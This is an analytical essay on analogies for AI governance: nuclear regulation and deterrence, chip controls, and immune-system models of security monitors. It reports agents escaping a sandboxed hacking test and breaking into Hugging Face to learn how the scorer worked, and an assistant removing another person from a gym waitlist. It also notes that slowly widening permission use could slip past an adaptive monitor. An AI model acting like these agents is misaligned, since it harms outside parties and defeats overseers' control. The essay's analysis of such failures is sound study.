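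In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors. They found that costs rose much less in many other countries, which also had regulators, and fell in South Korea. Critics object that the Korean figures came from the industry. If the figures are roughly right, building the same design repeatedly may have affected South Korea's costs more than the strictness of its rules did. This applies to AI only loosely, because an AI company can copy a finished model for almost nothing, and each new generation is a new design.

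Some people blame the industry's relations with the public instead. An essay that Gruber (2026) quotes approvingly says that nuclear companies talked over ordinary people for two decades and had no public trust to draw on when accidents came. In 1976 Weinberg called public acceptance "the question that we missed rather badly". The essay adds that utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but many of the cancellations came earlier. Utilities began dropping orders in the mid-1970s, when electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast and interest rates rose. The point about trust applies to AI more easily than the cost figures do, because it concerns how people react to a technology they didn't ask for and can't inspect.

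Government support also complicates Andreessen's story. In 1957 Congress limited what a reactor's owner would have to pay after an accident, because companies were unwilling to build reactors without that protection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that scholars now study nuclear liability law as a way to handle large-scale harm from AI. A similar limit would help AI companies but weaken their financial incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

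Andreessen's view of nuclear regulation has since become American policy. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC, which he accused of protecting Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the downsides. According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. It requires the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation do some harm.

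Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. The builders had started with an incomplete design, and the main contractor went bankrupt in 2017. A quicker licensing decision from the NRC would not have prevented either problem.

The order is weak evidence about AI, because the United States has no AI licensing commission to reform. It is more useful to someone designing such a commission. Eighteen months is a short wait for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but an AI developer would probably have replaced its model by then.

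## The autoimmune disease comparison, from computer security to AI agents

A safety measure can itself do harm, as critics of nuclear regulation say of the rules that delayed American reactors. Autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack the body, is a biological example. In *Where do autoimmune diseases come from?*, the science writer David Quammen lists multiple sclerosis, type 1 diabetes and lupus, and says there may be more than 100 others. He adds that scientists still don't know why the attacks begin. That makes it harder to argue from the disease to AI, because such an argument depends on the cause.

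In the 1990s, computer scientists modeled a working security method on the immune system and could measure its errors. Writers on AI risk have used the comparison much more loosely, mostly in blog and forum posts, and they disagree about what the immune system stands for.

### How the body avoids attacking itself

Each T cell, a kind of white blood cell, carries receptors that bind only to molecules of a certain shape. The body makes these receptors by shuffling segments of genes more or less at random. The shuffling produces T cells that can respond to microbes the person's ancestors never encountered, but also some that respond to the body's own proteins.

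Young T cells mature in the thymus, a small organ behind the breastbone. Other cells there display fragments of the body's proteins, including some otherwise made in only one place, such as insulin from the pancreas. A T cell that binds strongly to one of these fragments usually dies. This process, called negative selection, removes many of the dangerous cells, but some escape into the blood even in healthy people.

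Regulatory T cells restrain the self-reactive T cells that escape the thymus. Scientists expected mice whose thymus was removed three days after birth to have weak immune systems, but the mice developed autoimmune diseases instead. In the 1980s Shimon Sakaguchi found that he could protect them by injecting T cells from healthy mice, which suggested that some T cells hold others back. He identified these regulatory cells in 1995.

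Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell were meanwhile working on a strain of mice whose males lived only a few weeks because their T cells attacked their organs. The strain had appeared by chance in the 1940s at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where scientists were studying the effects of radiation. In 2001 Brunkow and Ramsdell traced the disease to a single damaged gene and showed that damage to the human version causes a rare and severe autoimmune disease, mostly in boys. Sakaguchi and others then found that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

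Self-tolerance, the set of mechanisms that stop the immune system from attacking its own body, can fail in several ways. After a strep throat infection, antibodies against the bacterium sometimes bind to proteins in the heart and damage its valves. Some people inherit genes that make autoimmune disease more likely. Quammen reports a theory that some of these genes helped people survive infections in the Bronze Age and during the Black Death. Drugs can also cause autoimmunity. Checkpoint inhibitors, which treat cancer by releasing a brake on T cells, leave some patients with an inflamed gut or thyroid.

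### Negative selection in a computer

In 1994 Stephanie Forrest, Alan Perelson and colleagues turned negative selection into a way to detect computer viruses and other intrusions. Antivirus programs mostly searched for viruses that somebody had already identified, so they missed new ones. Forrest and colleagues instead gave the computer a record of what was normal and had it look for anything else. The method has four steps:

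1. Record the computer's normal data or activity as strings of ones and zeros.
2. Generate other strings at random as candidate detectors.
3. Discard every candidate that matches a normal string.
4. Compare the remaining detectors with whatever the computer does next, and treat any match as a possible intrusion.

A match doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose two five-digit strings match if they agree in three neighbouring positions. If the normal string is 10110, the program discards the candidate 10101, because both begin with 101. It keeps 01001 as a detector, because it differs from the normal string in every position. If a virus later changes the normal string to 01010, its first three digits match the detector's, and the program raises an alarm. This works without anyone knowing beforehand what the virus will do. Each computer can also have its own random detectors, so a virus that gets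 past one machine may not get past the next.

The method needs much more computation when normal activity is varied. Suppose a random detector has a 5% chance of matching any given string. If the matches are independent, 45 detectors will all miss an intrusion about 10% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 45 times). With 100 normal strings, only about 0.6% of candidates survive step 3, so the program has to generate about 7,600 to find 45 detectors. With 200 normal strings, it needs about 1.3 million. Forrest and others soon found ways to produce detectors with less computation.

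A harder problem is that normal activity changes. If someone installs a new accounting program, its activity won't be in the record, and the detectors may treat it as an intrusion. The body also has to tolerate harmless foreign material, such as food and gut bacteria. In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to signs of damage, not to everything foreign. Uwe Aickelin and other computer scientists later tried to apply her idea to intrusion detection. Such a monitor would ignore the accounting program unless there were also signs of damage, such as files disappearing. It would raise fewer false alarms, but it might not react until an intruder had done some harm.

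### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI monitor checks a million actions a day on a company's computers, and 10 of them are hostile. The monitor flags and blocks 99% of hostile actions, but also 0.1% of harmless ones. On most days it will catch all 10 hostile actions, but it will also block about 1,000 harmless ones, so any given alarm has only about a 1% chance of being right.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because the monitor already catches nearly everything. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, and it applies to any search for something rare.

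The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks. Suppose the monitor gives every action a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold, and the scores of harmless and hostile actions follow two bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms from 1,000 a day to 10 would also cut the detection rate from 99% to about 87%. The monitor would then miss more than one hostile action a day, up from one every ten days.

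Cancer doctors face the same trade-off. Bukkuri (2026), in *The mask of sanity*, describes the immune system as a classifier that sorts healthy cells from malignant ones using imperfect signals. If it is too tolerant, cancers grow, and if it is too aggressive, it attacks healthy tissue. Checkpoint inhibitors make it more aggressive, which improves tumour control but causes more immune side effects, a pattern Bukkuri says is consistent with randomised trials. The only way to reduce both errors is to make healthy and malignant cells easier to tell apart. Noise, ageing, chronic inflammation and deceptive signals make them harder to tell apart.

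Bukkuri also models an immune system whose baseline for what is normal changes over time. It treats abrupt changes as abnormal but absorbs gradual ones into the baseline. An AI monitor that kept updating its record of normal activity would probably have the same weakness. An agent that exceeded its permissions by slightly more each day might never set off an alarm.

Whether 1,000 wrongful blocks a day are too many depends on how much harm they do. The monitor makes about 100 wrongful blocks for every attack it stops, so it is worth having only if an attack would do more than 100 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That is likely if a block delays an email by a minute, and much less likely if it cuts off a hospital ward from its patients' records.

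The company could also ask its staff to confirm each alarm before the monitor acts. Steven Hofmeyr and Forrest used human confirmation in a later system, partly to remove detectors that kept raising false alarms. But at five minutes per alarm, checking about 1,010 alarms a day would take 84 hours, which is full-time work for about eleven people.

### Three ways of applying the comparison to AI

Writers have used the immune system and its disorders to make at least three different claims about AI. Only one of the documented examples is about autoimmune disease, and the others use cancer or its treatment.

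| What goes wrong | What writers compare it with | Remedy the comparison favours |
|---|---|---|
| Security software attacks the computers it protects | Autoimmune disease | Restrain the defence |
| A misaligned AI system turns on the society it belongs to | Cancer | Strengthen the defence, or never build the system |
| Regulation damages a useful technology | Chemotherapy | Regulate less, or more narrowly |

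The autoimmune example comes from a forum writer who uses the word "contration" for competition between autonomous programs. The writer warns that cyber-defence agents could become hypersensitive and go on the offensive, and says AI would then have an autoimmune disease.

Ordinary antivirus software has already done something similar. In April 2010 an update from McAfee wrongly flagged a normal part of Windows as a virus and quarantined it. This disabled computers in many countries, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations. The forum writer's example, the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, fits less well. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, but the software hadn't wrongly flagged anything as an attack. Better testing might have prevented both failures, but only McAfee's involved the trade-off between false alarms and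 missed attacks.

The same writer extends the comparison to conflicts between different groups' agents and to AI models that get worse because developers train them on AI-generated text. Neither is much like autoimmunity. Two companies' security agents attacking each other are more like two armies than one body. When a model gets worse from training on its own output, no defence has malfunctioned, and the writer's other comparison, to inbreeding, fits better.

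The comparison supports a policy in which a company lets a security agent isolate a suspicious program, a step the agent can reverse, but requires a person's approval before the agent deletes files or does anything to another company's computers. The regulatory T cell is a reasonable model for this policy because it restrains other immune cells without removing them.

*The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer*, a short blog post, finds a reason for hope in the healthy immune system, which holds off microbes that evolve far faster than people do. The post attributes this to the immune system's much greater resources, since whole organs serve it, while a microbe is a single cell. By analogy, people might be able to restrain an AI system that adapts faster than they do.

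The author admits to knowing almost nothing about immunology beyond a few YouTube videos, and one of the post's main claims, that the immune system cannot rewrite its own source code between generations, is only half right. The genes that parents pass on stay mostly fixed, but immune cells shuffle their receptor genes, and the cells that make antibodies keep mutating theirs during an infection. So the immune system succeeds partly by adapting quickly. The post says that the defence works because the attackers are comparatively simple. A highly capable AI system would not be simple, and might have as much computing power as the people and programs trying to restrain it.

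### Cancer and the treatment of cancer

Autoimmune disease would suit the claim that a misaligned AI system is a part of society that turns on the whole, but the clearest published example uses cancer. *superintelligence is cancer*, a forum post, tells a story about a colony of microbes in which some cells might become "super-cells" that multiply and adapt faster than the rest. Some theorists in the story suggest that good cells could harness a super-cell to destroy their enemies. Others doubt the good cells could control it, because it would be bigger, stronger and smarter than the cells that keep order. The post then explains that the super-cells stand for both cancer and superintelligence.

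The choice of disease matters because cancer and autoimmunity call for opposite treatments. Doctors give many autoimmune patients drugs that suppress the immune system, and some cancer patients drugs that remove restraints on it. If misaligned AI is like cancer, society needs stronger defences against it. If it is like autoimmune disease, the danger comes from a system that society already relies on for defence, such as an AI that controls a country's air defences, and giving that system more power would make the danger worse.

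Lengerich (2023) uses cancer to argue against broad licensing of AI. He compares it to chemotherapy, which may stop a fast-growing threat but also kills healthy cells that divide quickly. Chemotherapy weakens the immune system, so a patient can die of a common cold. The immune system here stands for people's ability to recognise threats by experimenting and to fund a response. Lengerich prefers something like immunotherapy, which directs T cells against a specific cancer.

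Bukkuri's work gives this some biological support, because it predicts that targeted treatments will have less widespread side effects than checkpoint inhibitors. But a targeted treatment needs a marker to aim at. One successful therapy for blood cancers attacks cells that carry a protein called CD19. Some healthy cells also carry CD19 and develop into the cells that make antibodies, so patients can lose much of their ability to make them. Regulators following Lengerich's advice would have to find a marker for dangerous AI, and harmless systems might share it.

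In Lengerich's analogy, regulation suppresses the immune system, which is almost the reverse of saying that regulation is an immune system that overreacts. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, comes closer to the second claim, though without the biology. It says the larger danger of a new technology lies in "what we might do in response". Allergy would be a better comparison for that claim than autoimmunity, because in an allergy the immune system overreacts to something foreign and harmless, such as pollen, and not to the body itself.

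The allergy comparison would also leave open the main question, whether AI is harmless. A doctor treating a pollen allergy already knows that pollen is harmless to most people, but supporters and opponents of regulation disagree about AI, so neither side can use the comparison to persuade the other.

### Whether health is the default

The best objection to these comparisons comes from Henry Lieberman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Introducing myself*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he argues that whether AI's goals will match ours depends on whether people's goals will ever match one another's. He thinks we can only program AI "in our own image", so it will reproduce our virtues and faults. He also uses a disease as an analogy, calling society "schizophrenic" because some institutions, like science, are set up for cooperation, while others, like business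 and politics, mainly compete. If people learned to cooperate, he says, we would get benevolent AI "for free".

One commenter pointed out that schizophrenia is not the same disease as split personality. Another agreed and added a more general objection, that comparing misaligned AI to a human disease implies that health is the default and that a good outcome will follow naturally once we find and remove the causes of the illness. But with AI, the commenter wrote, there is no natural good outcome, and "a perfectly healthy paperclip maximizer is still a disaster for humanity". The paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment, is an AI system that has no malfunction but uses up everything people need because its only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible.

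This is a strong objection to Lieberman's promise of benevolent AI for free. Other commenters made the related point that even if everybody agreed on what values an AI system should have, developers would still have to find out how to give it those values. One compared Lieberman's worry to arguing about which lunar crater to land in before anyone has built the rocket.

The objection has less force against a comparison with autoimmunity, because the body isn't self-tolerant by default. The thymus has to destroy dangerous T cells throughout childhood, and regulatory T cells have to restrain the rest for life. In the mice that Brunkow and Ramsdell studied, one damaged gene was enough to cause a fatal disease. A writer could use this to argue that AI will be safe only if people keep working to make it safe.

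Part of the objection remains, however. Immunologists know what a healthy immune system does because they can examine millions of healthy people. Developers, unlike immunologists, have to decide what their system is for, and nobody has a healthy example of a very powerful AI system to compare it with.

How much this objection matters depends on the kind of AI. A company whose security agent starts blocking legitimate programs knows how its computers worked before, so it has a healthy state to restore. The objection applies much more strongly to agents that work well at the wrong thing. The Indian Express' *'We need to slow down'* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia whose user had asked it to book a place in a popular gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and removed another member from the waiting list, which the user hadn't asked it to do. It was good at getting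 a place in the class, but nothing made it respect the other people who wanted one, so it wasn't ill in any useful sense.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in an environment it believed had no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face described an intrusion into "part of our production infrastructure" in a statement quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society's *Is AI the End of the World as We Know It?*. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and The Indian Express says they knew they were cheating.

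The break-in doesn't fit the autoimmune comparison, in which a defence attacks what it protects. The agents weren't guarding Hugging Face, and they didn't mistake it for an enemy. A laboratory leak is a closer comparison, because the test was part of OpenAI's safety work and so a safety measure arguably caused the harm. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through faulty drains at Pirbright, an English site where scientists studied the disease and a company made vaccines against it, and infected cattle nearby.

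The idea of a part that turns on the whole fits a little better. OpenAI made and ran the agents, which damaged a company that much of the AI industry depends on. But an immune cell attacks tissue because its receptors bind to something there, whereas Hugging Face was useful to the agents only as a source of information about the test. They were more like students who break into a teacher's office to find the marking scheme. This supports the commenter's objection about health, because the agents were pursuing a good score and were capable enough to look for it somewhere OpenAI hadn't considered.

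The incident also shows a problem with Forrest's method. In a hacking test, attacks on computers are normal activity. A program that learned from such tests would discard the detectors that matched an attack, and might miss a real one. DT Next reports that the agents were on the internet for days before anyone noticed. A better monitor for this case would check only which computers the agents contacted, since they had no reason to contact any outside the test.

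### Whether the agents went "rogue"

A newspaper column in DT Next says the agents had "gone rogue" and quotes Nate Soares, co-author of a book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. Soares calls the break-in "GPT's first felony" and stresses that the agents acted on their own initiative. He thinks it shows that developers haven't learned how to make AI care about people, and he wants a global agreement to slow AI development.

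Archer (2026), who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, disagrees in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra. They think the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because a system with general intelligence would see when carrying out an instruction literally had become absurd. They argue that language models can't step back from a plan that keeps failing and ask whether it makes sense, as a person can, because the models only extend a story that somebody else has started. On this view, the break-in exposed a limit of the agents' intelligence.

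Archer and Suhendra assume that a system that understood the absurdity would stop. But people often do things they know are wrong, and if the agents knew they were cheating, they may have been similar. Archer and Suhendra could reply that a model can produce the words "this is cheating" without reflecting on them. They may be right, but the result for Hugging Face was the same. The disagreement matters more for prevention, because better judgement might fix the problem if the agents didn't understand, but could make them more dangerous if they understood and didn't care.

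Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argued in April, three months before the break-in, that stories about AI with a will of its own reveal more about the people who tell them than about AI. This is a fair warning against assuming that the agents wanted to survive or to be free. METR's account doesn't require either assumption, because the agents could do the damage while only trying to get a good test score.

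LawAI, the institute that published Maas's survey of analogies, uses a more neutral term, "containment failures", for this break-in and for similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. People can use the term without settling what the agents wanted or understood. It also makes whoever built the container seem responsible, whereas "rogue" puts the blame on the agents, which no court can fine or imprison.

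## Deterrence, chips as uranium and the pace of AI, 2025 to 2026

Inspectors and treaties slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, but the main reason the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other is usually thought to be fear of retaliation. Each had enough missiles in silos and submarines to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, which strategists called "mutual assured destruction". As AI became a contest between the United States and China, writers on AI turned to this part of nuclear history as well.

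The best-known result is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. MAIM is one part of a strategy whose other parts are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

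### Who deters whom

The argument for MAIM has four steps:

1. A country might turn a short lead in AI into an overwhelming one. The likeliest way is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If this produced superintelligence, the country could develop weapons that disable its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. The rivals can't trust a promise that it won't use such weapons. They also have to fear that it will lose control of what it builds. So they see the project as a threat to their survival.
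3. They threaten to sabotage it. They might start with covert cyberattacks and bomb its data centres if milder measures fail.
4. The leading country expects this, so it doesn't attempt the recursion, or it accepts limits and inspections.

The United States and China would each deter the other in this way. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, could make the same threat, because wrecking a data centre is easier than building a leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage is practical today. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and most AI companies have poor security.

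The threat works only if each side can see roughly how close the other is to a recursion. Each can count the other's chips and data centres and watch what its scientists are doing. It must also tell a recursion from a harmless use of the same machines, such as running a chatbot. Each side also has to know which projects would provoke an attack, since a country can't respond to a threat it hasn't understood. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to discuss their thresholds for an attack and allow some inspection. They also want data centres built far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

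### Seven conditions of nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that MAIM reliably meets any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, so no single step obviously calls for sabotage |
| Visibility | The victim can see missiles coming | A country might hide a project, or its rivals might misjudge how capable it is |
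| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| Surviving the first strike | Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows what an attack by advanced AI would destroy |
| A response that works | Missiles are very hard to stop | The rival might rebuild, or train its model somewhere else |
| Control | Warheads do nothing until somebody launches them | An AI system might escape its developers' control |
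| Shared understanding | Both sides know what would follow an attack | Governments have not adopted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these conditions apply only to retaliation. Under MAIM, a country acts before its rival has superintelligence, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. Fear of sabotage can also deter a project even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They say MAIM is more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

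This is a good reply, but it makes a different part of nuclear history relevant. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that had not yet started up. Iraq then put more money and people into a secret weapons programme, and some historians think the bombing made it more determined. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked roughly 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and Iran replaced them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz, which Stuxnet had hit. These cases suggest that sabotage can delay a project, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage stops a country from starting one.

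Unlike the United States and China, Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. A government considering sabotage would have to weigh the danger of domination against the danger of war. Suppose Chinese leaders put the harm of American domination at 100 and the harm of a nuclear war at 1,000. They think an American project has a 50% chance of leading to domination, and that sabotage would have a 60% chance of stopping it. Sabotage would then prevent an expected harm of 30 (0.5 × 0.6 × 100). A 5% risk of nuclear war would add an expected harm of 50, so they should hold back, but a 2% risk would add only 20, so they should attack. The two harms are equal at a risk of 3%, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. American leaders would therefore find it hard to tell whether the threat of sabotage was a bluff.

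Both sides of this debate cite American warnings that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 version to argue that China would take a terrible risk by sabotaging an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such warnings to argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold, since no rival has brought down the American power grid to find out where the threshold is. But if a vague threat protects the power grid, it may also protect data centres, which would make the threat to sabotage them much weaker.

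Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, find another weakness. A country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project saboteurs destroy, so it may as well continue. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because a country that decides not to attack keeps its cities. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that if it continued anyway, its rivals would know its intentions and could take stronger measures. But then the deterrent is mainly the threat of a wider war, which works only if the rivals seem willing to fight one.

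### What each side could see

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), doubts that either government could see enough of its rival's progress, or see it in time. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but new methods can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Arnold also points out that a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so each side has reason to treat monitoring as theft.

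The United States could misjudge China's progress in either direction. It might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Since missing a real breakthrough could mean permanent defeat, a frightened government would lean towards attacking early. Its rival would know this and might attack first.

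Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, which would make governments nervous with or without MAIM. Their plan includes inspections partly to reduce such mistakes. Governments would spy on each other anyway, but one that has prepared sabotage in advance can act on a false alarm much faster than one that hasn't. The plan could therefore make the situation worse if the threats came first and the inspections came late or never.

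Deterrence also depends on whether rivals have time to react. David Abecassis has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would be too short. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Both views rest on forecasts, since nobody has seen a full recursion.

They also disagree about whether one country could get far enough ahead. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, and think it could probably steal a model if it fell further back. A commenter on their post replied that recursive self-improvement could make a short lead matter much more. For example, if AI systems become twice as capable every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable. If they double every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable.

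### Cities or submarines

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) use the same Cold War history to recommend nearly the opposite policy. They want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, and Hendrycks and his co-authors warn against protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

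Both proposals have a basis in nuclear history, because nuclear stability required some things to be vulnerable and others to be safe. A 1972 treaty strictly limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, which left both countries' cities exposed. Both countries also hid missiles in submarines, so that neither could hope to win by striking first. In MAIM, data centres correspond to the exposed cities, while in the RAND strategy they are more like the hidden submarines. Which proposal is right depends on whether a government fears an attack on its data centres more than it fears what a rival will do with well-protected ones, and nuclear history can't show that.

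A possible compromise is to use vulnerability to reach an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly hope that threats of sabotage will push governments towards inspections. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather begin with mutual restraint and reassurance than with threats of preventive war. His approach avoids the danger of a mistaken attack, but it needs some trust at the start, and there is little between the United States and China.

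### Chips as the new uranium

Deterrence applies to governments that have something to lose. Many researchers propose keeping dangerous AI away from everyone else by controlling advanced chips, much as governments control the material for nuclear bombs.

Chips are in some ways a better target for controls than uranium. Uranium ore is fairly common, though hard to enrich, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates chip design. Stored uranium also stays usable for longer than anyone needs it, but chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that wants to keep up has to keep buying them.

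But an inspector learns much less from finding chips than from finding highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian uses and is therefore suspicious in large amounts. The same chip can be used to forecast the weather or to train a model to attack computers, and it looks the same in either case. Chips are also harder to detect because they aren't radioactive.

The amount of computing used to train a model depends on how long the chips run as well as how many there are. A developer can train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days or on 30,000 chips for 300 days, and each uses nine million chip-days. An inspector counting only chips would think the second project was less than a third of the size of the first. Inspectors would also need to know how long each group of chips had been running and what it was doing, which means seeing inside the data centre.

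The amount of computing needed for a dangerous model also falls as AI developers find more efficient methods, whereas physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs. If the computing requirement halved each year, then three years from now 12,500 chips could train in 90 days a model that takes 100,000 of the same chips today. An agency could lower its threshold every year, but it would then have to monitor many more companies, most of which would be doing nothing dangerous.

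The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China, but journalists have reported large-scale smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) concludes that export controls can delay the spread of a technology but can't prevent it. Such controls also give the excluded country a reason to develop its own chips.

Chips matter less once a model has been trained, because anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer of them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes work by Sastry and colleagues on controlling computing power. They admit that a released model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They borrow the general idea of controlling an essential input and don't claim that chips closely resemble uranium.

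### How long a lead lasts

The value of chip controls therefore depends on how soon open models, which anyone can download, match the best closed ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that the most advanced capabilities are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. Their estimate also counts models that people use through a company's servers as publicly available, so downloadable models may be further behind.

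Test scores suggest open models still trail the leading closed model. In late September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave that model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 on its index of general ability. According to SiliconANGLE, the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open models it cited. The difference in scores doesn't convert directly into how many months behind open models are, and a model with a lower overall score may still be good enough to do a particular kind of harm.

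Nuclear weapons spread far more slowly. The United States tested the first bomb in 1945, and North Korea, the tenth country to build one, held its first test 61 years later. Even if open models took two years to catch up, that would be very short by comparison. An AI agency that aimed to keep a capability rare for decades, as the IAEA does with nuclear weapons, would almost certainly fail.

A few months can still be useful. Suppose a new closed model can find serious flaws in the software that runs water companies, and an open model will be able to do so six months later. If the developer lets the water companies use its model first, they have six months to repair the flaws. If they need two years, they will be exposed for the other 18 months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help in this way.

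### The case against non-proliferation

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn raise three issues in their *AI Frontiers* article, one of which is the scarcity of chips. They also argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's greatest effect on world politics has come from weapons. Most uses of AI are commercial, and even armed forces will often use it for tasks such as planning and logistics. Limiting who can have AI would therefore mean giving up much more than limiting who can have plutonium.

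They also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes how others treat that country. AI, like engines or electricity, becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, so there is no moment when a country "gets" it. They concede that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

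This contrast between nuclear weapons and AI is too sharp. The United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of bombs after their first, so they evidently thought quantity and quality mattered. Some AI capabilities also have a threshold. A model that can almost break into a power company's network does no damage to it, while a slightly better one might cause a blackout. A policy could try to delay the spread of a few such capabilities without restricting the rest of AI.

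Horowitz and Kahn see the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. They prefer to adapt existing bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the International Telecommunication Union. These bodies are good models when everybody gains from following the same rules, as airlines do when shared standards let their planes land abroad. But a criminal gang that uses AI to break into banks gains nothing from a common standard, so the banks would need some other protection.

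The Federation of American Scientists, which began in 1945 among scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, takes a similar view of the differences in its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026). It stresses the role of private companies, and that AI's risks come from how its capabilities interact with institutions and infrastructure. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) keeps the nuclear comparison for the scale of the possible harm. But he thinks treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads so cheaply, and wants rules that can change at "software speed".

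### Resilience as the alternative

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, the obvious response is to prepare for them. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, because people and organisations take time to adopt it, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They still think AI is important, and count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

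They define resilience as taking action before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does, and sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting things that help a society through any shock, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the ability to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts in government and requiring AI companies to disclose more;
- direct defences that are useful however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for finding flaws in software;
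- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as encouraging open models and having several competing regulators.

They hope that people who disagree about AI will accept the first three groups, and they recommend caution with the fourth. Their grouping shows where the real conflict is. A government can fund early-warning systems while it restricts the most dangerous models, but it can't both encourage companies to release powerful models and prevent them from doing so.

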